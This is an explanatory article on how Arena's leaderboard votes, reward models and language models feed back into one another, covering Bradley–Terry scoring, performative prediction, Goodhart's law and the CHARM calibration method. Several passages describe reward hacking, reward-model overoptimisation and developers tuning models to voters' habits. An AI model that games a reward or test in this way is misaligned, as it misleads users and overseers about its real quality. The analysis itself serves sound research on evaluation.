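# Feedback loops between AI leaderboards, reward models and the models they rank

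## How do leaderboards, reward models and language models feed into one another?

A language model leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by their results on a shared test. On Arena, the largest leaderboard based on human votes, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its main table, for text chat, covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes in the version dated November 22 (Arena, 2026).

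The same votes are useful for building models. After its initial training on text, a language model goes through post-training, which shapes how it answers and what it does well. Much of post-training consists of pushing the model toward answers that people prefer, and Arena's votes are a record of those preferences. Developers can train on the votes directly. They can also use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer, and that they can use in place of human voters as often as they like. The new models then collect new votes on Arena, so the leaderboard ranks models that its earlier votes may have helped train.

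### From a vote to an arena score

Suppose a user asks for help with a letter to a landlord. In a battle, Arena picks two models, sends both the request and shows their letters side by side. The user votes for one letter or a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Arena explains in its *FAQ* that a vote counts toward the ranking only if the models were still anonymous when the user cast it. Arena also screens for answers that leak a model's identity and drops users whose voting looks statistically anomalous, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

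Adding up millions of such votes is less simple than it sounds. A plain win rate would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a long audit of Arena. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each competitor one strength and derives win probabilities from the difference between strengths. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

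P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Arena's software estimates the models' strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. The landlord vote adds one term, log P(A beats B), which slightly raises the left-hand model's strength and lowers the right-hand model's. The change is larger if the result was an upset. Once the right-hand model's strength drops, other models' wins over it also count for a little less.

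For publication Arena puts the strengths on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. It multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. The result is the arena score. With D as A's lead over B in points, and a tie as half a win for each side, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Real leads near the top are much smaller. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. Those are odds of 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, which correspond to a lead of about 56 points (400 × log₁₀ 1.38).

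| Lead in arena score | Win rate the formula implies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | First over second place, November 22, 2026 |
| 34 | 55% | First over fifteenth place, same table |
| 56 | 58% | First over twentieth place, from Hays and colleagues |
| 222 | 78% | First place over Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, November 22, 2026 |
| 400 | 91% | The scale's reference point |

With gaps this small, noise matters. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model goes on the leaderboard. By a rough calculation, 1,000 votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength give a score a 95% confidence interval of about 20 points either way. With 10,000 votes, the interval narrows to about 7 points either way, which was the gap between first and second place in November. Arena therefore publishes a rank spread beside each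 rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given all the models' confidence intervals.

Arena does not show all models equally often, so it reweights the votes to keep unequal sampling from biasing the scores. It can also add terms to the difference in strengths to account for other biases. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena gave each bias its own coefficient to keep it from affecting the estimated strengths. Style control works in the same way, estimating arena scores with measured features such as length and formatting held equal.

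Giving each model a single strength is still a strong simplification. It implies that if model A tends to beat B, and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. It also means that the score of a model that is superb at code but dull at writing letters depends on how many users asked for each. Separate tables for coding, expert questions and other categories help, but the overall score still depends on the mix of users and requests.

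### From a vote to a reward model

The landlord vote can also go into a quite different calculation. A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with y⁺ for the answer the person preferred and y⁻ for the other. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

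This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with answers in place of competitors. If the reward model scores the left-hand letter 0.32 above the right-hand one, it implies a 58% chance that a person prefers the left-hand letter (a 56-point lead on Arena is also 0.32 before rescaling). The user did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.58, or 0.54. If the user had chosen the other letter, the loss would have been 0.87. Training then changes the reward model's internal weights to raise the winner's score and lower the loser's, in proportion to the probability it had given to the letter the user rejected.

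The leaderboard fit uses the names of the two models and the result of the vote, plus a few measured features if style control is on. The reward model uses the text of the answers and not the names, so it can score answers that nobody has voted on, including those from models that don't exist yet. It can also score answers wrongly, because any feature of the text that tends to accompany a win can raise the score. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists length and elaborate style among the known biases.

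Once a developer has a reward model, it can use the scores in three ways:

- In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.
- The scores can label data for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The developer collects two answers to each prompt, marks the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the language model on the pairs. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model itself. In place of the reward it puts a measure of how much more likely the model now makes an answer than its starting version did. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on pairs of this kind.
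- The developer can sample several answers, say sixteen, and keep the one with the highest score. This works when a user is waiting for a reply, and it also works as a way to produce examples for further training.

In each case, the language model shifts toward answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not a person would agree with the scores. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model produces answers that score higher without being better.

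Reward models now also feed into Arena's leaderboard. According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026, to give a new model a provisional arena score before enough people have voted. AutoEval takes prompts and existing answers from live battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers with a reward model trained on millions of Arena's own votes. It converts the difference in scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.58 for one side and 0.42 for the other. These votes enter the usual Bradley–Terry fit together with human votes on other models.

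To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank models released later. The ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When the true gap between two models was over 10 points, AutoEval picked the better one more than 90% of the time. The test was fair because the models were new to the reward model. But Arena also recommends using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. The developers of the tested models probably hadn't yet used it to choose among versions, so the 0.98 correlation doesn't show how accurate the scores will be once developers do.

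### Four channels from the leaderboard to the models

A leaderboard like Arena can affect the models it ranks through four channels. Its votes and prompts become training data, its scores become a target for calibrating reward models, tests before release help developers choose a version, and a high rank brings users and money. Much more is publicly known about what passes through these channels than about what developers do with it.

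Anyone can train on some of Arena's votes. One public dataset, which LMArena uses to demonstrate its ranking software, holds about 140,000 of them. Developers get more data than the public. Arena tells users in *How It Works* that it shares some of their feedback with developers, and states in its policy that it shares conversation data when it tests an unreleased model. A developer that serves its own model over the internet also receives every prompt Arena sends to that model, but not the rival's answer or the vote. Singh and colleagues, whose audit ran from January 2024 to April 2025, used each developer's share of battles to estimate how much data it had received. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

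Large developers mostly do not disclose whether, or how heavily, they train on this data. LMArena has written that "labs use LMArena feedback to build more reliable models," but this was in an announcement of a paid evaluation service, and "use" could mean anything from reading a report to training on the conversations. Singh and colleagues qualify their account of what private data could do for a developer with the words "if used". The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their post-training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents from how the models behave.

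Arena scores, as opposed to individual votes, can enter training through the reward model. Suppose a reward model's scores imply that one language model wins 80% of the time against another, while their arena scores imply 45%. A developer can treat the gap as an error and shift the rewards until the win rates match. Zhu and colleagues built and tested such a leaderboard-calibrated reward and published their code, so anyone can copy the method. Large developers say little about how they build their reward models, and it's hard to tell whether any of them does this. A less direct influence is easier to document. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* offers a test that uses 16,038 preference labels from Arena. A developer who picks a reward model by its result on this test is selecting for agreement with Arena's voters, even if the training data contains no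 Arena votes.

A leaderboard can affect which version of a model gets released, even if the developer doesn't train on any of the votes. Arena lets developers test several unreleased versions under code names and gives them the results privately, so they can release the one voters liked best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models in 2025. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena argued that if the tests help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

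The public does not see the scores of versions that a developer dropped, or how much weight the developer gave an arena result compared with its own tests. Unusually, some of this information became public for Llama 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces a statement in which Arena called Meta's experimental entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that the version Meta released had no such tuning and so ranked lower.

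Hays and colleagues cite evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as a credible sign of quality, and Willison wrote in April 2025 that investors were using the scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. A high rank plausibly helps a developer improve its models, since money pays for computing power and staff, and users supply conversations that the developer may be able to learn from. Outsiders cannot easily measure this effect because developers rarely publish how their traffic and revenue moved after a change in rank. The popularity of top-ranked models is weak evidence for it, because better models would attract users without any leaderboard.

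On Arena's own site, votes directly affect which models users meet. In February 2026 Arena introduced Max, a router that uses more than five million votes to send each prompt to the model rated most capable for it. In May Arena announced that Max would be the default in direct chat, where a user talks to one model. Arena turns some direct chats into battles, and in these it found the advantage for models from the organization whose model had written the earlier turns. So, at least in principle, past votes decide which developer's model starts the conversation, and this biases the next vote toward the same developer. Arena's correction is meant to remove this bias from the scores, but it does not change how many users meet the favored model.

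### Self-fulfilment, sameness and validity

These channels raise three questions. One is whether rankings are self-fulfilling, meaning that they help cause the order they report, so a different published order would have led to a different later one. If first place brings a developer more users, money and prompts, the developer may keep first place partly because it already had it. A stable ranking isn't enough to show this, since a developer that is better would also stay on top.

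Developers who learn from the same voters may produce models that answer in much the same style. Their models may also have the same relative strengths and weaknesses, a state called monoculture. It isn't obvious that this will happen. If developers compete to be first within many smaller groups, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price, as Hays and colleagues assume in their analysis, then a developer with no hope of leading the overall table has a reason to be good at something else.

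A score is valid if it supports the conclusion people draw from it. Someone who picks the top model for work usually takes its arena score as a sign of latent quality, the general ability a ranking is meant to measure. But the score may instead reflect benchmark-specific training, which targets the tasks, format or judges of one test and may not make the model any better at that person's work.

A leaderboard can influence the models it ranks and still rank them correctly. If first place brings in money that pays for real improvements, the ranking has helped to cause its own order but is still right about which model is better. If every developer tuned its models to Arena's voters equally hard, the order might stay the same while the scores rose for reasons that have little to do with ability.

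## What does the theory of performative prediction say about such loops?

Performative prediction is the study of what happens when publishing or using a prediction changes the data later used to test it. Most statistical theory assumes that predictions have no such effect, which is true of weather forecasts but not of many other predictions. A forecast of light traffic on a road can send enough drivers there to jam it. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video puts it at the top of the page, which makes a click more likely. A leaderboard could either reinforce its own ranking or undermine it, since first place can bring a developer the money to stay ahead but can also show rivals which model to copy.

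The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces concern about forecasts that affect their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. For example, a candidate's share of the vote may depend on the published forecast of that share. This relationship can be plotted in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side. If the result changes continuously with the forecast, the curve runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the forecast and the result are equal.

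*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field, extended this idea from single published numbers to predictors that learn from data.

### The distribution map

A predictor has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once people use that predictor. For a bank that predicts which borrowers will default, D(θ) describes the borrowers and their defaults after the bank has used θ to set interest rates. Borrowers with a high predicted risk get a high rate, which makes them more likely to default.

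Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly predictor θ does on data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that θ itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

θ determines the predictions and also shapes the data distribution, D(θ). A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to D(θ), so refitting on newly collected data gives the same predictor. Retraining repeats this refit, with θₜ₊₁ as the best fit to D(θₜ).

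Checking stability takes only one dataset and one refit, but checking optimality would require knowing what data every other predictor would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never contradict the predictor, even if a different one would have done better.

### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and

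P(heads) = 1/2 + μX + εθX, while the forecast is 1/2 + θX.

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.3 and X = +1 (X = −1 is the mirror image), then with θ = 0 the forecast is 50%, but the coin comes up heads 60% of the time.

A forecaster who sees this refits to θ = 0.1. The new forecast raises the chance of heads to 63%, so the next refit gives 0.13, followed by 0.139 and 0.1417. Each refit sets θ to μ plus ε times its previous value. θ converges to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, where the forecast is 64.3% and the coin comes up heads 64.3% of the time.

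This forecast is exactly right, but it does not have the lowest loss. With squared error, the average loss is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², where p is the true chance of heads and q is the forecast. The first term measures the coin's unpredictability, which is greatest for a fair coin, and the second measures the forecast's inaccuracy. By exaggerating, a forecaster can push p further from 1/2 and reduce the first term by more than the exaggeration increases the second. Substituting for p and q gives a loss of 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

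| Predictor | Forecast | True chance of heads | Unpredictability | Inaccuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1, which ignores the forecast's effect | 60% | 63% | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| θ = 0.143, performatively stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| θ = 0.25, performatively optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the data as they are, from steering, which makes the data easier to predict. They call a platform's ability to steer people its performative power. In the coin example, moving from the stable point to the optimum would raise the loss by 0.0115 if the coin did not react. The coin's reaction lowers the loss by 0.0161, so the net effect is a fall of 0.0046. Ordinary retraining reverses this move. At the optimum, θ = 0.25, the data show 67.5% heads, so a refit gives θ = 0.175, and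 later refits bring it closer to the stable point, 0.143.

If a higher forecast lowers the outcome, as with traffic, ε is negative. With ε = −0.3, the stable point is 0.077 and the optimum is 0.0625, so the best forecast is now lower than the stable one.

### When retraining settles down

Retraining found the stable point for the coin, but it doesn't always. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges under three conditions.

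The data must not be too sensitive to the predictor, so W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ must hold for any two predictors. W is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution were a pile of soil, W would be the smallest average distance the soil must be carried to turn one pile into the other. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ, which helps keep the best fit from moving far when the data change. Finally, the loss must be smooth, meaning that when a data point or the parameters move, its slope changes by at most β times as much.

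If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point θ*, and retraining approaches it from anywhere:

‖θₜ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

If the predictor changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fit then moves by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below one, each refit brings any two predictors closer together, so there can't be two stable points. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial gap. At 0.9, it takes 66 rounds, which is a lot if each round is a new generation of language models.

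Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions does:

- Suppose the outcome is always 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error, so that γ = β. With ε = 0.5, retraining converges to 2. With ε = 1 there is no stable point, and every refit adds 1. With ε = 2 there is a stable point at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.
- Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. The loss is a straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is, unless it starts exactly at 0.
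- A loss with a sharp kink can have the same effect. In their example, θ alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).

Retraining can still converge when a condition fails. In a simulation with data on 18,357 borrowers, Perdomo and colleagues also tried retraining that takes one small step per round. It converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities they tried was within the limit set by their theorem for that method.

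If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point is within 2Lε/γ of every optimum, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to changes in the model. So a developer who just keeps refitting ends up close to an optimum when the loop is weak, but stable points and optima can be far apart when it is strong.

Much of the later work tries to relax these conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a version that requires the loss to be convex only in the predictor's outputs, which is easier to satisfy for neural networks. If the loss is not convex at all, retraining is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is close to zero. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable predictor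 may not exist in the harder cases, or may be computationally intractable to find. Common learning algorithms can still reach a stable mixture, in which the developer picks among several predictors at random. They may need many deployments to do so, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reduce that number.

### Reward models and rankings as predictors

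A leaderboard loop fits this framework in two natural ways, because the reward model and the ranking both predict votes.

| In the framework | Reward model as the predictor | Ranking as the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ | The reward model's internal weights | One strength for each language model |
| Data from D(θ) | Answers by language models trained on its scores, with people's votes on them | Battles that take place after the ranking appears |
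| Retraining | Fitting the reward model to the new votes | Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the new votes |
| Stable | The new votes give the same reward model | The new votes give the same ranking |

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the reward-model version. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect new votes and retrain the reward model after each round of training the language model on its scores. At a stable point, further training cannot raise the language model's scores, and the reward model is still the best fit to votes on the resulting answers. The paper gives no guarantee that the process reaches such a point quickly.

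The convexity assumption is clearly the weakest, since the reward model is usually a large neural network. Even for a simple reward model, the Bradley–Terry loss has a curvature of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a win, so the curvature falls from 0.25 for an even match to about 0.01 when one answer is predicted to win 99% of the time. A small penalty on large parameters helps restore curvature. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting language model should also help, because it makes the answers change less for a given change in the rewards, which lowers ε.

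In this version, the loop mainly changes which answers people compare and need not change their taste. A reward model that captured the voters' taste perfectly would therefore be the best fit whatever the language models wrote, and it would be stable from the start. Real reward models only approximate that taste, and the best approximation depends on the answers in the data. For example, a reward model fitted to short answers may need correcting once training has made the answers long.

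A developer shouldn't want performative optimality here, because the reward model with the lowest performative risk is the one whose effects make votes easiest to predict. A reward model could make votes easier to predict by encouraging language models that sometimes give excellent answers and sometimes terrible ones, since voters would then agree on the winner.

In the ranking version, a battle between models A and B replaces the coin flip. Suppose A would win 60% of the time if the published table showed a tie. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points on Arena's scale. If a published lead helps A as much as the forecast helped the coin (ε = 0.3), the stable ranking puts A ahead by 102 points, with a win rate of 64.3%. The table is accurate, but publishing it produces nearly a third of the lead. Nobody could detect this from the votes alone, because they would look the same if A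 won 64.3% of the time and nobody read the leaderboard.

But this loop exaggerates the lead without determining which model leads. Suppose Arena had wrongly published B as a 90% favorite. A would then win only 48% of battles, so B would stay ahead for one more round. The next ranking would show B with a 52% win rate, A would win 59.4% of the battles after that, and A would be back in first place. More generally, when the convergence theorem applies, there is only one stable ranking, and early mistakes disappear over successive rounds. A ranking can be self-fulfilling in the long run only if one of the theorem's conditions fails.

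The limit on sensitivity is the easiest condition to break, because people may react more to a model's rank than to its score. Suppose A would win 60% of its battles against B without any effect from rank, and being on top adds 15 percentage points to a model's win rate. A then wins 75% if it is on top and 45% if B is, so whichever order is published first persists. The leading models are so close that a much smaller bonus could have the same effect. If November's 51% win rate for first over second place already includes the bonus, any bonus over half a percentage point would let either order last.

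Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that targeted changes to fewer than 1% of votes can change which model ranks first on a leaderboard. If money and users go to the top-ranked model, such a small change in the votes can lead to a large change in later data.

### Where the framework fits badly

A bank has thousands of applicants, and no single one affects its data much. But a few developers build most of the leading language models, so one company can change the data abruptly by releasing or withholding a model. Each developer also trains its own reward models, while the votes on Arena depend on all the developers at once.

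Kehrenberg and colleagues cover several set-ups with more than one predictor. At a performatively stable equilibrium, each predictor is the best fit to the data the predictors jointly produce. At a Nash equilibrium, no developer could lower its own loss by switching to another predictor, even after accounting for how the switch would change the data. Retraining can converge to a performatively stable equilibrium under conditions like those above, but in some set-ups it becomes chaotic. These results assume that developers want to predict well, whereas on a leaderboard they want to win.

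Votes also only compare models with each other. If every developer improves its models by the same amount, win rates may not change, so the leaderboard could greatly affect quality without changing the scores. A model's rank can also depend on which other models are present. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaderboard Hacking* that a developer can raise a model's rank by adding irrelevant models to the comparison.

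The pool of models keeps changing too. Each release adds another strength to θ, whereas the basic framework assumes a fixed set of parameters. It also assumes that the same predictor always leads to the same data, but a 2024 ranking would have a different effect if Arena published it again today. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version with memory, in which the next distribution depends on both the current predictor and the previous distribution. For example, 80% of the data might stay the same while 20% respond to the predictor. That is closer to Arena, where old models still appear in battles after new ones arrive. But this version requires the rules of the response to stay fixed, and language models improve for many reasons unrelated to leaderboards.

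A more basic problem is that nobody knows ε. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had collected a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers mostly add an invented reaction to a real dataset. To measure the map for a leaderboard, someone would have to publish different rankings and record what developers and users did after each. Arena has only one history, so the theory can show which loops are possible but not how strong Arena's is.

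### Goodhart's law and strategic classification

People often describe these problems with Goodhart's law, the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In his original 1975 version, the economist Charles Goodhart expected patterns in data to break down once someone tried to use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways this can happen. For a leaderboard, the goal is latent quality, and the measure is an arena score or a reward.

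- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose true quality and noise each vary among versions of a model with a standard deviation of 10 points. A version that scores 20 points above average is then, on average, only 10 points better.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not far outside it. Voters might prefer 300 words to 100, and a reward model that learned this could go on rewarding length at 3,000.
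- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure. A developer who cares about first place can tune a model to the voters' habits, whether or not this helps anyone who uses it for work.

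How much damage optimising an imperfect measure does depends partly on the measure's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If a few answers have rewards far above their quality, hard optimisation is likely to find them.

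Goodhart's law concerns whether a measure still tracks a goal, while performativity concerns whether the data react to a prediction. Either can occur without the other. Someone who picks the top scorer from a list of finished models gets the regressional Goodhart effect even though nothing has reacted to the scores, whereas a ranking that rewards real improvements is performative but still accurate. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that data can also react to a prediction without any manipulation, as when drivers jam a recommended road.

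Stability also doesn't guarantee that predictions track quality, because the loss in both leaderboard versions compares predictions with votes and doesn't include latent quality. If voters favor longer answers regardless of quality, a reward model that does the same can be stable.

Strategic classification is closer to the adversarial case. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes it as a game in which an institution announces a decision rule and people then spend effort or money changing their features to get a better result. For instance, a loan applicant might open another credit account. Perdomo and colleagues show that this is a special case of performative prediction, and that the institution's best rule, given how people will respond, is the performative optimum. Their theorem needs only a limit on how much the data move, not knowledge of what people want or how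 hard it is for them to change.

The distinction between gaming and improvement is the part of this work that matters most for leaderboards. Podimata separates causal features, which change the real outcome when a person changes them, from proxy features, which don't. Studying more makes a student better qualified, but moving to a school with weaker classmates only improves the student's class rank. Likewise, a developer can improve a model by teaching it to make fewer algebra mistakes, or game the leaderboard by teaching it to put more headings in its answers. Length is harder to classify because an extra paragraph may be padding or may contain a drug interaction warning that the user needed, and a vote for the longer answer looks the same in both cases.

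## How is a reward model calibrated to a leaderboard?

Zhu and colleagues' method, CHARM (Chatbot Arena calibrated reward modeling), matches a reward model's win rates to a leaderboard's. It requires only published arena scores, not individual votes.

An arena score is an average over many users and requests, while a reward model has to score single answers. Most doubts about the method come from this difference.

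### Models with inflated rewards

Zhu and colleagues used five open reward models to score about two dozen language models' answers to the 805 questions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. Language models with higher arena scores mostly received higher rewards. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small open model whose rewards sometimes exceeded those of much stronger models. Its arena score was 1216, 56 points below that of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

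The overrated models had all been trained with preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. Zhu and colleagues suspect that shared training methods or datasets explain the bias. If a language model and a reward model learned from similar preference pairs, the language model may have learned the traits that the reward model scores too highly.

Language models that judge answers by writing out a verdict can have the same problem. In a test on 1,000 prompts that compared answers from the SimPO model and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, the judge Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B chose the SimPO model's answer 662 times. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, chose it only 213 times.

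### Fitting the offset

CHARM starts with one overrated model, O, and one reference model, R. In the main experiment, O was the SimPO model and R was GPT-4o-mini. O's arena score was 56 points below R's, which the arena formula converts to an expected win rate, P, of 42% for O. The win rate implied by the reward model, P̂, is the average of σ(s_O − s_R) over all prompts, where s_O and s_R are the rewards for the two models' answers to a prompt.

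Suppose P̂ comes to 80%. The mismatch degree measures how far the reward model is from the leaderboard:

MD = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P) = 0.38 / 0.58 = 0.66.

The denominator is the largest possible error, so the measure runs from 0 to 1. The example's numbers are close to the real ones. The worst of the five reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (Skywork), had a mismatch degree of 0.639 on this pair, which corresponds to a win rate of about 79%.

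The developer then adds a fixed offset, Δ, to every reward that O receives, chosen so that the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) equals P. This average rises steadily with Δ, so only one value fits. For each prompt, the answer with the higher reward after the offset is labelled as preferred. The reward model is trained on these relabelled pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

The developer can then discard the offset. Because the reward model's only input is text, it can fit the changed labels only by scoring some features of the answers differently. A correction fitted to two models could therefore also improve the rewards given to other models.

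The offset can make the average predicted win rate match the leaderboard and still leave many labels wrong. If the reward model puts O ahead by the same margin on every prompt, a predicted win rate of 80% means a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. The leaderboard's win rate of 42% means a margin of −0.32, so the offset is about −1.71. Labels that favored O on every prompt now favor it on none. If voters would have preferred O's answer 42% of the time, the share of wrong labels has fallen from 58% to 42%.

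Real margins vary, which helps, but the offset can still leave the worst mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the margin is 2.5 on half of the prompts and 0.7 on the other half, which again gives a win rate of about 80%. The offset is now about −1.99, which flips the labels only where the margin was 0.7. A single offset moves every margin by the same amount and can't change their order, so if the reward model's worst mistakes are the answers it overrates most, those mistakes remain.

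Separate offsets for different kinds of request partly fix this, though the same problem remains within each kind. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories and found mismatch degrees from 0.32 for maths and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. Fitting an offset to each category raised Skywork's average on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, from 71.4 to 72.3.

### Tests that don't depend on Arena

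Zhu and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts from a large public preference dataset and had both models answer them. Each of the five reward models scored the answers and then trained on its own relabelled pairs. As a control, each also trained on the same pairs labelled by its original scores, without the offset.

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers in chat, maths, code and safety. The two answers often differ only subtly. The table gives the percentage each reward model got right.

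| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Chat, original | Chat, control | Chat, calibrated | All areas, control | All areas, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-RM | 0.528 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

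Skywork's 5.2-point gain in chat is substantial, and the control shows that extra training alone doesn't explain it. The gains outside chat are small. BTRM, the least biased of the five, ended slightly below its original average of 66.3.

Reward models with a higher mismatch degree therefore seem to gain more. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Skywork on eleven pairs of language models and found a correlation of 0.75 between mismatch degree and improvement. However, all six pairs with a mismatch degree above 0.5 included the SimPO model, and none of the other five exceeded 0.23. The correlation may be largely due to this one model's answers making good counterexamples.

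It's also unclear how much the exact arena scores contributed. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the calibration with newer scores, the gap between the two models had shrunk from 57 points to 38, which raises the lower-scoring model's expected win rate from 42% to 45%. Skywork's overall result barely changed (71.4 instead of 71.5), though its chat score fell from 73.9 to 72.5. This suggests that the calibration may not need frequent updates. It also suggests that the leaderboard was useful mainly for showing that the SimPO model deserved lower rewards, and that a rough guess at the size of the gap might have worked nearly as well.

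The gap may shrink because of how the pair is chosen. Picking the pair with the largest mismatch favors models whose rewards are too high, but also models whose arena scores happen to be too low, which is another instance of the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether calibrating a reward model improves the language model trained with it. They used Skywork, before and after calibration, to label pairs of responses for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They then tested the resulting models on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. With lenient marking, the starting model followed 72.1% of instructions, compared with 72.3% after training with the original rewards and 74.5% with the calibrated rewards.

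With strict marking, the gain in instructions followed was only one point. The number of prompts with every instruction followed rose from 307 to 312 out of 541, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels also came from the same two models' answers, so calibration increased how often GPT-4o-mini's answers were preferred. Qwen may simply have benefited from imitating GPT-4o-mini more. A control that always preferred GPT-4o-mini's answer would help distinguish this effect from better judgement on individual prompts.

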